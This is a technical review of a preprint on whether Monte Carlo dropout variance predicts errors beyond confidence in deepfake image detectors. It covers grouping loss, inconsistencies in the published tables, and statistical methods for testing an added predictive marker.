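Gardoș used confidence bands from 0.55 to 0.65, 0.65 to 0.75, 0.75 to 0.85 and 0.85 to 0.95. The variance partitions were a split at the median and comparisons of the top and bottom 40%, 30% and 20%. The table gives the gaps for the mildest and most extreme partitions, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Confidence band | EfficientNet-B4, median split | EfficientNet-B4, top and bottom 20% | ResNet-18, median split | ResNet-18, top and bottom 20% |
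|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.004 (−0.006 to 0.014) | 0.010 (−0.004 to 0.024) | 0.003 (−0.007 to 0.013) | 0.006 (−0.006 to 0.018) |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.006 (−0.005 to 0.017) | 0.013 (−0.002 to 0.028) | 0.004 (−0.007 to 0.015) | 0.008 (−0.005 to 0.021) |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.010 (−0.002 to 0.022) | 0.020 (0.005 to 0.035) | 0.006 (−0.006 to 0.018) | 0.011 (−0.003 to 0.025) |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.030 (0.014 to 0.046) | 0.040 (0.022 to 0.058) | 0.025 (0.010 to 0.040) | 0.033 (0.016 to 0.050) |

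In the top band, high-variance predictions were wrong more often for both networks, and the interval for the difference excludes zero under every partition. The gap grows steadily as the partition becomes more extreme. For EfficientNet-B4, it is 0.030 when split at the median, 0.034 for the top and bottom 40%, 0.037 for 30% and 0.040 for 20%; for ResNet-18, it is 0.025, 0.028, 0.031 and 0.033. This pattern is consistent with risk rising gradually with variance rather than jumping at a particular value.

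The gap is positive in all 32 combinations of network, band and partition. These are weaker evidence than 32 independent results would be, because the four partitions of a band reuse the same predictions and both networks were tested on the same images. Confidence can also vary within a band 0.10 wide, so part of each gap may come from differences in confidence rather than in variance.

Gardoș reports only the differences between the groups, not their error rates, so judging how useful a gap of 0.03 is requires an assumption. If 10% of the predictions in the top band are wrong, as they would be if the network were calibrated, a gap of 0.03 corresponds to error rates of 8.5% in the low-variance half and 11.5% in the high-variance half. A reviewer who read the high-variance half of 1,000 such predictions would find about 57 of the 100 errors, compared with 50 in a random half. The grouping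 loss between the halves is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.03², or about 0.0002, a tenth of the lower bound that Perez-Lebel and colleagues measured for ConvNeXt Large on ordinary images.

The same gap would matter even less at lower confidence. A calibrated network is wrong 40% of the time at 0.60 confidence, so EfficientNet-B4's median gap of 0.004 would separate error rates of 39.8% and 40.2%. Knowing the variance would hardly change how anyone used those predictions.

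### Near-perfect ranking overall, small gaps within bands

These small gaps seem surprising given how well dropout variance separated errors from correct predictions over the whole test set, with an AUROC of 0.9995 for EfficientNet-B4 and 0.9971 for ResNet-18. ResNet-18's 44 errors and 556 correct predictions form 24,464 pairs, and in only about 70 of them did the correct prediction have the higher variance. For EfficientNet-B4, this happened in about 6 of 12,159 pairs.

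Gardoș attributes the contrast to the low-confidence predictions, which dominate the overall figure. Pairs of a low-confidence error and a high-confidence correct prediction are easy to rank, and no single band contains such a pair.

That explanation is sound in general, but with only six misordered pairs, separation is unlikely to be weak in any band that contains both errors and correct predictions.

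On ResNet-18, entropy, and therefore confidence, had an AUROC of 0.9923, slightly below that of dropout variance. This is a hint in favour of variance, but the order was reversed on EfficientNet-B4. Disagreement among five separately trained networks did worse than dropout variance on both designs, with an AUROC of 0.9892 for EfficientNet-B4 and 0.8842 for ResNet-18, but Gardoș did not repeat the band test with this measure.

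### Gardoș's conclusion

Gardoș concludes that variance should not replace confidence. When confidence is below about 0.85, variance mostly repeats the information in the confidence score and adds little. Among confident predictions, it separates those with more residual risk from those with less, so it can serve as a secondary signal when deciding which answers to withhold or send to a person. Gardoș describes the effect as modest and does not claim that variance is a general measure of trust.

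This is a fair reading of the top band, but the evidence that variance helps *only* there is weaker. The text describes the lower bands as indistinguishable from zero, yet EfficientNet-B4's interval for the gap in the 0.75 to 0.85 band excludes zero under the two most extreme partitions. Even with the median split, the interval for that band reaches 0.022, inside the range for the top band. The lower bands may contain a real effect that the test was too small to detect.

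The journal version also includes a caution that the reviewer wrote and Journal of High School Science added just before publication. Both networks separate real from synthetic images almost perfectly, so the effect might be concentrated at high confidence because the test set is easy. On harder images, more of the errors could have high confidence, and variance might flag more or fewer of them.

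### What the bands leave out

The mean μ is the probability that an image is synthetic, which can differ from the predicted confidence. The network labels an image synthetic with a confidence of 0.90 if μ is 0.90, and genuine with the same confidence if μ is 0.10. Gardoș's bands run from μ = 0.55 to μ = 0.95, so they contain only images that the networks labelled synthetic.

This excludes about half the test set. EfficientNet-B4 labelled 303 of the 600 images genuine, and 12 of those were synthetic. ResNet-18 labelled 294 genuine, of which 19 were synthetic. These missed deepfakes cannot appear in any band, so the only errors in the bands are genuine photographs that a network labelled synthetic. EfficientNet-B4 made only 9 such errors and ResNet-18 made 25, which is very few for intervals as narrow as the published ones.

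Missed deepfakes may matter more outside the laboratory. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* tested another detector, trained largely on OpenFake, on 1,057 real images and 163 deepfakes collected from actual use. The detector correctly classified 99.2% of the real images but only 77.9% of the deepfakes. It therefore labelled about 36 deepfakes as genuine and 8 or 9 real images as synthetic, so roughly four in five errors were missed deepfakes, which Gardoș's bands exclude.

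One could include them by defining confidence as the larger of μ and 1 − μ. The variance would not change, because the probabilities of the two categories have the same variance. But the two labels can have different error rates at equal confidence, so an analyst would need to compute the gaps separately for each label. Otherwise, the analyst could mistake a difference between the labels for an effect of variance.

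The bands also stop at 0.95. Gardoș's histograms show synthetic images concentrated at high probabilities, so a good share of the synthetic labels may lie above that limit. An organisation would be most likely to act on those labels without checking. The median gap widens across the four bands and might be larger still above 0.95, but it cannot widen indefinitely. Of the predictions to which a calibrated network gives 0.99, only 1% are wrong, so the median gap would be 0.02 even if all the errors fell in the high-variance half.

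### One dropout run against the average of 20

Gardoș also tested whether Monte Carlo dropout helps because it averages many runs, as the Bayesian interpretation suggests, or just because it adds noise. Gardoș compared an ordinary prediction, a single run with dropout on, and the average of 20 runs.

| Network and method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4, dropout off | 97.0% | 0.067 | 0.0114 |
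| EfficientNet-B4, one dropout run | 98.7% | 0.055 | 0.0125 |
| EfficientNet-B4, average of 20 runs | 96.5% | 0.072 | 0.0135 |
| ResNet-18, dropout off | 93.0% | 0.138 | 0.0411 |
| ResNet-18, one dropout run | 95.3% | 0.090 | 0.0454 |
| ResNet-18, average of 20 runs | 92.7% | 0.139 | 0.0427 |

A single run with dropout on had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on both networks, while averaging 20 runs was no better than leaving dropout off. In a further experiment with 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 runs, a single run again had the lowest ECE on both networks. For ResNet-18, the ECE rose with each increase in the number of runs, from 0.089 with one run to 0.128 with 50.

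The Brier score is less favourable to the single run. For any one image with true label y (1 for synthetic, 0 for genuine), the squared errors of the runs satisfy

average of (pₜ − y)² = (μ − y)² + σ²

so a typical single run has a higher Brier score than the average of all the runs, by exactly the mean variance. EfficientNet-B4's single run in the table beat the average on this score, which must be partly the luck of one draw. In the experiment with different numbers of runs, the average of 20 had the better Brier score on both networks, at 0.0122 against 0.0177 for EfficientNet-B4 and 0.0423 against 0.0478 for ResNet-18.

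Calibration error follows no such rule. When runs disagree, averaging moves the probability towards 0.5, which improves the calibration of an overconfident network and worsens that of an underconfident one. At least some of ResNet-18's predictions were probably underconfident. It was right 93% of the time with dropout off, so even complete certainty on every image would have overstated its accuracy by only 7 points, but its ECE was nearly 14 points. This underconfidence may be why more averaging made its calibration worse.

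Some researchers read dropout variance as a measure of what a network has not learned. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, a 2025 analysis of detectors and image generators, for example, uses Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian networks to separate epistemic uncertainty (from lack of knowledge) from aleatoric uncertainty (from noise in the data). Gardoș argues against assuming that dropout variance measures lack of knowledge. If one noisy run can match or beat an average over 20, then dropout can affect calibration without anything like a Bayesian average, and the variance may largely reflect the noise in the runs.

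This argument is indirect, since a single run has no variance and the comparison concerns only the probabilities. Gardoș's test of different dropout rates is more direct evidence. Raising the share of units switched off from 10% to 50% increased EfficientNet-B4's mean variance from 0.0003 to 0.0020, and ResNet-18's from 0.0009 to 0.0041. Each network had learned exactly the same things at both settings, so the size of the variance cannot by itself measure how much it had failed to learn. The ranking of images by variance might still reflect lack of knowledge, if unfamiliar images stay near the top at every rate. But a variance threshold chosen at one dropout rate would flag a very different number of images at another.

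## Testing whether the second estimate adds to confidence

A difference in error rate between the low-variance and high-variance predictions in a confidence band shows that variance adds information only if the two groups have the same confidence. In a band 0.10 wide, their confidence may differ. The top band in Gardoș's test includes predictions at both 0.86 and 0.94, although a calibrated network is wrong on 14% of those at 0.86 and 6% of those at 0.94. If more of the high-variance predictions lie near 0.86, they will have a higher error rate, even if variance would not help a reviewer who knows the exact confidence.

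### Differences in confidence within a band

Suppose a network is calibrated, its confidences are spread evenly across a band 0.10 wide, and its variance depends only on confidence, falling as confidence rises. Splitting the predictions at the median variance then also splits them at the median confidence. The two halves differ in average confidence by 0.05, so the error rate is 0.05 higher in the high-variance half. Between the 20% of predictions with the highest variance and the 20% with the lowest, the gap is 0.08. Every gap in Gardoș's table is smaller than the corresponding figure here, so differences in confidence could in principle account for all of them.

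Real variances also depend on other things, which weakens their link with confidence and shrinks the gap. The calculation below, which is original to this report, shows that the link should be much stronger in the top band than in the others.

Dropout changes the logit z from run to run, and a small change in z changes the probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. Variance is a squared quantity, so

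variance of p ≈ (p(1 − p))² × variance of z

For example, suppose the logits of two images both have a variance of 0.25 across runs. If the first image has a predicted probability of 0.86 and the second 0.94, the variance of the probability is about 0.0036 for the first and 0.0008 for the second, a more than fourfold difference.

The factor (p(1 − p))² falls 7.2-fold across the band from 0.85 to 0.95, from 0.0163 to 0.0023, but only 1.18-fold across the band from 0.55 to 0.65, from 0.0613 to 0.0518. Variance therefore follows confidence closely within the top band and hardly at all within the lowest.

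To turn this into an expected error gap, one has to assume something about the variance of z. Suppose it differs between images for reasons unrelated to confidence or errors, and that its logarithm has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8. About two-thirds of the images then have a logit variance within a factor of 2.2 of the median. The value 0.8 is only an illustration. The gap follows in three steps:

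1. The logarithm of the probability variance is the sum of a part that depends on confidence and a part that is noise. Across a band, the first part has a standard deviation s of roughly ln(fall)/√12, which is 0.57 in the top band and 0.05 in the lowest.
2. The correlation between confidence and log variance then has a size of r = s/√(s² + 0.8²), which is 0.58 in the top band and 0.06 in the lowest.
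3. Confidences that lie evenly across the band have a standard deviation of 0.0289. If one treats both quantities as normally distributed, a median split on variance separates the average confidences by 2√(2/π) × r × 0.0289, or about 0.046r. In a calibrated network, that is also the error gap.

| Confidence band | Fall in (p(1 − p))² | Expected median gap if variance adds nothing | Published gap, EfficientNet-B4 | Published gap, ResNet-18 |
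|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 1.18-fold | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | 1.47-fold | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 2.16-fold | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 7.2-fold | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.025 |

The expected gaps are close to the published ones, although in this model variance gives no information about errors beyond what confidence already gives. The pattern across bands doesn't depend much on the choice of 0.8. With 0.5, the expected gaps are 0.004, 0.010, 0.019 and 0.035, and with 1.2 they are 0.002, 0.004, 0.008 and 0.020. The top band has by far the largest gap in each case.

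The model matches the published gaps less closely for the more extreme partitions. For the top and bottom 20%, it gives gaps of 0.005, 0.011, 0.022 and 0.047. Its gap in the top band is three-quarters larger than for the median split, while the published gaps rise by only about a third.

This is an alternative explanation of the pattern, but it does not refute Gardoș. The model assumes calibration, and neither network was calibrated. EfficientNet-B4 had an error rate of 0.035 and an ECE of 0.072, so, as with ResNet-18, at least part of its miscalibration came from underconfidence. Where a network is underconfident, it makes fewer errors than its confidence implies, so differences in confidence may produce a smaller gap. Still, an analyst has to rule out this explanation before attributing a gap of 0.03 to variance, and a band of 0.10 is too wide for that.

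### Grouping loss created by binning

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove a general version of this point. When an analyst replaces exact scores with bins, the grouping loss changes as follows:

grouping loss after binning = original grouping loss + variance of C within the bins

Here C is again the share of correct answers at each exact score. The added term is never negative, so binning can only inflate the grouping loss. A classifier with no grouping loss will appear to have some once an analyst merges its scores into bins.

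For a calibrated classifier whose scores are spread evenly within bins of width w, binning adds w²/12 to the apparent grouping loss, or 0.00083 for a width of 0.10. If the scores cluster at the two ends of each bin, it can add as much as w²/4, or 0.0025. The published error gap of 0.03 between two halves corresponds to a grouping loss of only about 0.0002, so bin width alone can create several times as much apparent grouping loss.

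The method of Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtracts this term and also corrects for chance. For groups with nⱼ predictions and error rates eⱼ, in a bin with n predictions and an overall error rate e, the chance correction is

Σ (nⱼ/n) · eⱼ(1 − eⱼ)/(nⱼ − 1) − e(1 − e)/(n − 1)

In the earlier example of 200 predictions between 0.85 and 0.95, there were 4 errors among the 100 low-variance predictions and 12 among the 100 high-variance ones. The uncorrected grouping loss is 0.04² = 0.0016. Subtracting the chance correction of 0.00036 leaves 0.00124. If the network is calibrated and its confidences lie evenly across the band, binning accounts for up to 0.00083 of that. This could leave only about 0.0004, a quarter of the original figure, as evidence of a real difference in risk at equal confidence.

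With real data, an analyst can correct the error gap between variance groups without assuming calibration or evenly distributed scores. Perez-Lebel and colleagues fit a smooth curve of accuracy against confidence and measure how much it varies within each bin. The analyst can fit the same kind of curve and average it over the actual confidences in each variance group. Suppose the curve predicts error rates of 9% for the low-variance group and 11% for the high-variance group. If the observed gap is 3 percentage points, differences in confidence explain 2 of those points, and 1 is left for variance to explain.

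### Discrepancies in the published table

Another problem is that several figures in Gardoș's table of gaps do not seem to fit the test set. The checks below are also original to this report and use only numbers from the preprint.

If two groups each contain m images, the gap between their error rates is a multiple of 1/m. ResNet-18's gap of 0.003 between the halves of the lowest band therefore requires at least 286 images in each half, or 572 in the band. If the band had an odd number of images, the halves would differ in size by one, and fewer images could produce a small gap. Comparing the top and bottom 20% is a stricter check because those groups are the same size. ResNet-18's gap there is 0.006, which requires at least 154 images in each group, or 770 in the band. But all four bands together could hold at most 306 images, the number ResNet-18 labelled synthetic out of the 600 in the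 test set.

EfficientNet-B4's Brier score limits how many images its lowest band can contain. A score of 0.0135 over 600 images means a total squared error of 8.1. Each of the 21 errors contributes at least 0.25, which leaves about 2.9 for the correct predictions. A correct prediction between 0.55 and 0.65 contributes at least 0.35² = 0.1225, so the band can contain at most 23 of them. Adding all 9 genuine photographs that the network labelled synthetic brings the maximum to 32. With 32 images, the top and bottom 20% would have about six each. The smallest possible gap above zero would then be about 0.17, but the published gap is 0.010.

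The perfect ranking by entropy also conflicts with the table, which shows a positive gap in error rate between the variance groups in all four bands. An error-detection AUROC of 1.0000 means that every error had lower confidence than every correct prediction, since even one pair in the wrong order would have reduced the figure to 0.9999. EfficientNet-B4 was therefore always wrong below some level of confidence and always right above it. At most one band can contain that level, so at most one can include both errors and correct predictions. In each of the other bands, both variance groups must have the same error rate, either 0% or 100%, and the gap must be zero.

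The 1.0000 is probably not a misprint, because it is consistent with the network's ordinary AUC for telling synthetic from genuine images. If confidence separates errors from correct predictions perfectly, the network puts 108 of the 90,000 pairs of a synthetic and a genuine image in the wrong order, one for each combination of its 12 missed deepfakes and 9 mislabelled photographs. This gives an AUC of 0.9988, as Gardoș reports.

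The intervals are also hard to reconcile with a calibrated network. Such a network would be wrong on about 40% of its predictions in the lowest band, so an interval 0.02 wide would require about 18,000 images in each group. If there were very few errors, a much smaller sample could give an interval that narrow, but the gaps would then have to move in the large steps just described.

Other parts of the preprint raise questions about which images and which runs the figures describe:

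- In a breakdown of the test set by image generator, 129 images belong to DALL·E for EfficientNet-B4 and 156 for ResNet-18, although both networks are supposed to have the same 600 test images.
- EfficientNet-B4 with 20 dropout runs has an accuracy of 96.5% in the main results and 98.2% in the experiment on the number of runs.
- With the dropout rate set to zero, every run should be identical, but the mean variance is 0.0001 for EfficientNet-B4 and 0.0004 for ResNet-18. Some other source of randomness may have been active.

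The preprint does not explain these discrepancies. Averaging over many random subsamples could produce very small gaps, but Gardoș reports using a single subsample for each band, and averaging would not explain the discrepancy in a band where every prediction is right. A file with the mean, variance and true label of each test image would probably resolve the discrepancies.

Until then, the table is weak evidence that variance adds information. For the same reason, the table's close match to the calculation above is weak evidence that differences in confidence explain the gaps.

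### How biostatisticians test a new marker

Medical researchers have long had to ask whether a new blood test improves a risk score based on age, blood pressure and other established factors. Testing whether a second estimate adds to confidence is the same problem, with confidence as the established score, the second estimate as the blood test and an error as the disease.

Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, point out that a new marker should be tested by comparing the old score with the old score plus the marker, not with the marker alone. Comparing the AUROC of variance with that of entropy shows which of the two ranks errors better, but not how well they could rank them together.

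*Testing for improvement in prediction model performance* (Pepe, Kerr and colleagues, 2012) proves that ten ways of stating that a new marker, here the second estimate u, adds nothing to a prediction model are equivalent. One is that P(error | c, u) = P(error | c), in which case a reviewer who knows the confidence c can ignore u. Another is that the best score based on c and u has the same AUROC as the best score based on c alone. So if the risk of error varies with u among predictions of equal confidence, the best combined score must rank errors better than confidence does, and a second test to establish this is unnecessary.

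One step of the proof connects this with grouping loss. Write r(c) for the risk of error at confidence c, and r(c, u) for the risk once u is also known. Then

variance of r(c, u) − variance of r(c) = E[(r(c, u) − r(c))²]

The right-hand side is the part of the grouping loss that u explains. For the flag that marked 200 of 1,000 predictions at 0.95 confidence, it was 0.0064. It is zero only if knowing u never changes the risk.

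The proof also helps interpret another of Gardoș's results, that variance had a higher AUROC than confidence on ResNet-18. No score based on c and u can have a higher AUROC than r(c, u). If u adds nothing, r(c, u) is just r(c), which ranks predictions in the same order as confidence as long as risk falls with confidence. Variance could then beat confidence only by chance. The ResNet-18 result is arguably better evidence of added information than the error gaps, because it does not depend on bands. Confidence did better on EfficientNet-B4, but that counts for little against this evidence, since confidence was already perfect there. However, ResNet-18 made only 44 errors, so a few of them could have decided the order. The two labels may also carry different risks at equal confidence.

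The ten conditions are equivalent in theory, but tests of them can differ greatly in practice. Vickers and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 500 patients for each of many settings and compared three tests. The likelihood ratio test measures how much better a regression fits when it includes the marker, and the Wald test divides the marker's coefficient by its standard error. The DeLong test compares the AUROCs of the regressions with and without the marker.

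When the marker was useless, the first two tests wrongly detected an effect at about the intended rate of 5%. The AUROC test did so in less than 0.6% of cases, so it is far too conservative. When the marker and the established predictor were equally useful and unrelated to each other, the likelihood ratio test detected the marker in 90.5% of the datasets and the AUROC test in 35.9%. When the established predictor was worthless, the AUROC test's detection rate rose to 58.1%, while the likelihood ratio test's rate hardly changed. The AUROC test is therefore weakest when the existing score is strong, and confidence is usually a strong predictor of errors.

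Pepe and colleagues found the same excessive caution in their own simulations. They attribute it to analysts applying the test as if the fitted risks were fixed data, ignoring that the regression coefficients were estimated from the same patients. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, object that such simulations misuse DeLong's method and do not show that the AUROC itself is a poor measure. They propose a different AUROC test. The dispute matters little to someone who only needs to know whether variance adds anything, because they can use the likelihood ratio test, which neither side objects to.

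A real improvement can look negligible when measured by AUROC. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* notes that a statistically significant marker may barely raise the AUROC when the existing model's AUROC is already high. On ResNet-18, confidence alone reached an AUROC of 0.9923, so a second estimate could have raised it by at most 0.0077.

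This apparent insensitivity helped make another measure popular, the net reclassification index. Its continuous version is

2 × [P(risk goes up | error) − P(risk goes up | correct)]

where "goes up" means that adding u raises the estimated risk. The index ignores the size of the change, so moving a prediction's risk from 5% to 5.5% counts as much as moving it from 5% to 50%. Suppose a signal splits 1,000 predictions at 0.95 confidence into halves with error rates of 5.5% and 4.5%. The index is about 0.11, which may sound worthwhile, but a reviewer who read the riskier half would find only two or three more errors than in a random half.

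### Regression on confidence and the second estimate

A likelihood ratio test for a second estimate takes four steps:

1. For each labelled prediction in a held-out set, record whether it was wrong, its exact confidence c, its predicted label and the second estimate u. With two categories, c is the larger of μ and 1 − μ.
2. Convert confidence to the logit scale, L = ln(c/(1 − c)), and fit a logistic regression for the probability P of an error: ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + bL.
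3. Fit a second regression that also includes the second estimate: ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + bL + d ln u.
4. Take the increase in log-likelihood from the first regression to the second, and double it. If u adds nothing and the first regression has the right shape, the result exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large samples.

The logit scale suits this regression because a calibrated network has an error probability of 1 − c, which gives exactly a = 0 and b = −1. If the confidence needs only temperature scaling, b changes but the line stays straight. Other kinds of miscalibration make the line curve, and u can then appear useful merely because it fits the curve. Adding L² or a more flexible curve to both regressions reduces this risk. A confidence band is a very crude version of the first regression because it uses a single error rate for all confidences from 0.85 to 0.95.

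The coefficient d also measures the size of the effect. If d is 0.5, doubling u multiplies the odds of an error by √2, which raises a 5% risk of error to about 6.9%. Both regressions should include the predicted label, because deepfakes labelled genuine may be more common than genuine photographs labelled synthetic.

To test whether variance matters more at high confidence, an analyst can add the product of L and ln u as a predictor. Comparing which bands have intervals that exclude zero does not test this. EfficientNet-B4's gap is 0.020 larger in the top band than in the band below. Taken at face value, the published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.010 for that difference, so the evidence that the gaps differ is only borderline.

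The regression can use either the variance of the probabilities or the variance of the logits. Their logarithms differ by roughly 2 ln(p(1 − p)), which depends only on confidence, so a flexible curve for confidence absorbs the difference. The choice matters a lot when comparing high-variance and low-variance groups. The variance of the logits is safer there because it removes the 7.2-fold change across the top band, but the comparison can still be unfair. If dropout spreads each logit in proportion to its size, the logit variance rises 2.9-fold across the band, because the logit is 1.73 at a confidence of 0.85 and 2.94 at 0.95. The high-variance group would then have higher confidence instead of lower, which could hide a real effect.

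A regression on EfficientNet-B4's test set cannot show whether variance adds to confidence, because confidence alone already separated every error from every correct prediction. ResNet-18 made 44 errors, which would support a regression with only a few terms.

### Shuffling the second estimate within narrow bins

A permutation test avoids having to choose a curve for confidence. It works as follows:

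1. Separate the predictions by label, and sort each set into narrow bins of confidence, for example 0.02 wide.
2. Within each bin, form every pair of an error and a correct prediction, and count the pairs in which the error has the higher u. Add up the counts over all bins.
3. Shuffle the values of u among the predictions in each bin, and count again.
4. Repeat the shuffle 9,999 times. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffled counts at least as high as the real one, divided by 10,000.

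If u is unrelated to errors among predictions of equal confidence, every arrangement of its values within a bin is about equally likely, and the real count should be similar to the counts from other arrangements. Dividing the real count by the number of pairs gives the figure a reviewer needs, the AUROC for detecting errors among predictions of nearly equal confidence.

Narrow bins remove most of the problem described above. In the same illustrative model, cutting the top band into five bins of 0.02 reduces the expected gap from 0.027 to between 0.001 and 0.002. The gap falls by much more than a factor of five because, within each bin, confidence varies less and variance follows it less closely. But bins with no errors, or with only errors, contribute no pairs. With a few dozen errors in total, most narrow bins near the top may contribute none.

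### Log loss on held-out predictions

A significant result shows that u adds something, but not how much. To measure that, one can fit both regressions on part of the labelled data and compare their log loss on the rest. The log loss of a prediction is −ln of the probability the regression assigned to the actual outcome, so lower is better. Cross-validation rotates the part left out, so that every prediction is used in the comparison once.

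In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions at 0.95 confidence, a model that gives each prediction a 5% risk of error has an average log loss of 0.199. Adding the flag, which separates predictions with a 21% risk from those with a 1% risk, lowers the log loss by 0.051, to 0.148. A much weaker signal, which splits a confidence band into halves with error rates of 8.5% and 11.5%, lowers log loss by only 0.0013.

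Held-out data matter because an extra term always improves the fit on the data used to estimate it. On new data, a useless term raises the log loss by about 1/(2n) on average, where n is the number of predictions used for fitting. With 1,000 predictions, the increase is 0.0005, which is a sizeable part of the gain from the weaker signal. An average gain on held-out predictions is therefore less likely to arise by chance than a better fit on the fitting data.

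At the usual 5% significance level, an analyst needs about 3,100 predictions within the band to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 8.5% and 11.5%. That is more than five times Gardoș's entire test set. Detecting a signal as strong as the flag would take fewer than 100 predictions, so a small test set is enough to find strong signals but not to establish the modest effects that Gardoș describes.

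### Corrections for many comparisons

Gardoș reports 32 gaps, one for each combination of two networks, four bands and four partitions. Even if variance added nothing, each interval would have about a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above zero. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy for running so many tests, divides the 5% level by 32, giving about 0.16%. At face value, all eight gaps in the top band would pass this stricter standard, but the two gaps in the 0.75 to 0.85 band whose intervals exclude zero would not.

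The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when many of the tests reuse the same images. A permutation test can account for this overlap. In each shuffle, the analyst computes all the gaps, divides each by its standard error and keeps the largest result. A gap in the unshuffled data, divided by its own standard error, counts as significant only if it exceeds that largest result in at least 95% of the shuffles.

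Neither correction accounts for choosing the test after looking at the data. Gardoș's four-band test replaced an earlier single-band test that had already shown an effect. The later results show that the effect doesn't depend on one cutoff, but they don't confirm it on new data. It would be better to choose a single test in advance, such as the coefficient d over all predictions, and apply it to images that weren't used to choose it.

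Related images can also make a result look more certain than it is. Gardoș says that the analysis did not adjust for images that share a politician, a prompt or a source. A bootstrap that draws images one at a time treats ten similar pictures of the same rally as ten separate pieces of evidence. If the network makes the same mistake on all ten, the confidence interval will usually be too narrow. Drawing whole groups of related images avoids this problem, but a test set with 44 errors may still contain far fewer than 44 independent ones.

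## Which second estimates predict errors at equal confidence

Many papers report that one uncertainty score ranks errors better than another, but far fewer compare predictions of equal confidence and count how many are wrong. The clearest of these comparisons measure how far an input lies from data well represented in the training set.

### Distance from familiar data

Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, measure how familiar an image is with a number they call proximity:

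D(x) = exp(−d(x))

Here d(x) is the average distance from the input x to its ten nearest neighbours in a held-out set of images, measured between the network's internal features in the layer before the output. An average distance of 0.5 gives a proximity of 0.61, and a distance of 2 gives 0.14. The calculation needs no labels or repeated runs.

To test whether proximity matters at equal confidence, Xiong and colleagues did the following for each network:

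1. Sort the images by proximity into five groups of equal size, and keep the highest and lowest groups.
2. Draw 10,000 images at random from the high-proximity group, and pair each with a low-proximity image of similar confidence.
3. Do the same in the other direction, starting from the low-proximity group.
4. Pool the results into a high-proximity set and a low-proximity set with nearly the same average confidence, and subtract the accuracy of the second from that of the first.

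They applied this to 504 public networks trained on ImageNet. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant at the 5% level for more than 80% of the networks, and it remained significant for 72% after a Bonferroni correction. Isolated images were usually riskier. The difference tended to be larger in more accurate networks, and larger in transformers than in convolutional networks. As expected, temperature scaling hardly reduced it.

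Matching images one by one avoids the main weakness of Gardoș's wide confidence bands, but a small effect can still produce a significant result. With 20,000 images in each set and an accuracy near 75%, a gap of less than one percentage point is enough for significance. The p-values are also probably too small. If the images came from ImageNet's standard validation set of 50,000, each proximity group holds only 10,000, so each set of 20,000 must contain repeats, but the significance test assumes that all the images are independent. The 504 networks also share their test images, so their results are far from independent. The effect seems to be common, but these results don't show that it is large in every network.

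Overfitting may partly explain the confident errors on low-proximity (isolated) images. For these images, accuracy was 31.67 percentage points lower on the validation set than on the training set, compared with 0.6 points for high-proximity images. A network can memorise an isolated training image and become confident about it without learning anything that helps it classify other isolated images.

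Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, use a related measure, atypicality:

a(x) = −max over y of log p(x | y)

where p(x | y) is the density of category y at the input x. They estimate it by fitting a Gaussian distribution to each category's internal features in the training data, with the same covariance for every category. An image is atypical if it lies far from the centre of every category. For a language model, they use the negative log-probability that the model gives to the prompt.

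They then sorted predictions into a grid by confidence and atypicality. Within the same range of confidence, atypical inputs had lower accuracy and more overconfidence. Grouping by range controls for confidence less tightly than one-to-one matching, because atypical inputs can still have lower confidence than typical ones in the same range. However, each cell of the grid shows confidence minus accuracy, which corrects for much of that difference.

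Yuksekgonul and colleagues also prove that the effect occurs in a simple setting, logistic regression with Gaussian inputs and limited training data. Overconfidence there rises with atypicality, and rises more steeply when there are fewer training examples. An error in a fitted coefficient changes the logit in proportion to the input, so logits are less certain for inputs far from the centre. Suppose two inputs both have a fitted logit of 2.94, and so a confidence of 0.95, but the second is three times as far from the centre. If the standard error of the logit is 0.5 for the first, it is 1.5 for the second. Averaging over this uncertainty gives probabilities of roughly 0.94 and 0.90. An ideal forecaster would report these averaged probabilities, but a single fitted model gives 0.95 for both inputs.

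*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang et al., 2018) proposed an older estimate, the trust score. The score is the distance from an input to the nearest category other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the predicted category. If an image labelled "cat" lies 3 units from the cats and 6 from the dogs, and every other category is further away, its score is 2. Unlike proximity, the trust score can be high for an isolated image if the predicted category is much closer than the others. The paper mainly compares the score with confidence as an alternative way to rank errors, which doesn't show how much a reviewer would gain by having both.

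These results all predate 2025, and distance does not always help. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested the Mahalanobis method, a close relative of atypicality that also fits Gaussian distributions to internal features. They tuned it to recognise artificially corrupted images, and it did so better than any other method in their ImageNet benchmark. But on ordinary images it could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps the tuning made it respond to signs of corruption that have little to do with errors on clean photographs. A reviewer would need to check any distance measure on the kind of images they receive.

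### Separate kinds of uncertainty within one model

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles give several probabilities for each input. Researchers often split the entropy of the average prediction into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the runs + mutual information

The average entropy is usually called aleatoric uncertainty (ambiguity), and the mutual information is called epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge). If half the runs give 0.90 and half give 1.00, the average is 0.95 and its entropy is 0.199, of which 0.163 is average entropy and 0.036 is mutual information. If every run gives 0.95, the total is still 0.199, but the mutual information is zero because the runs agree.

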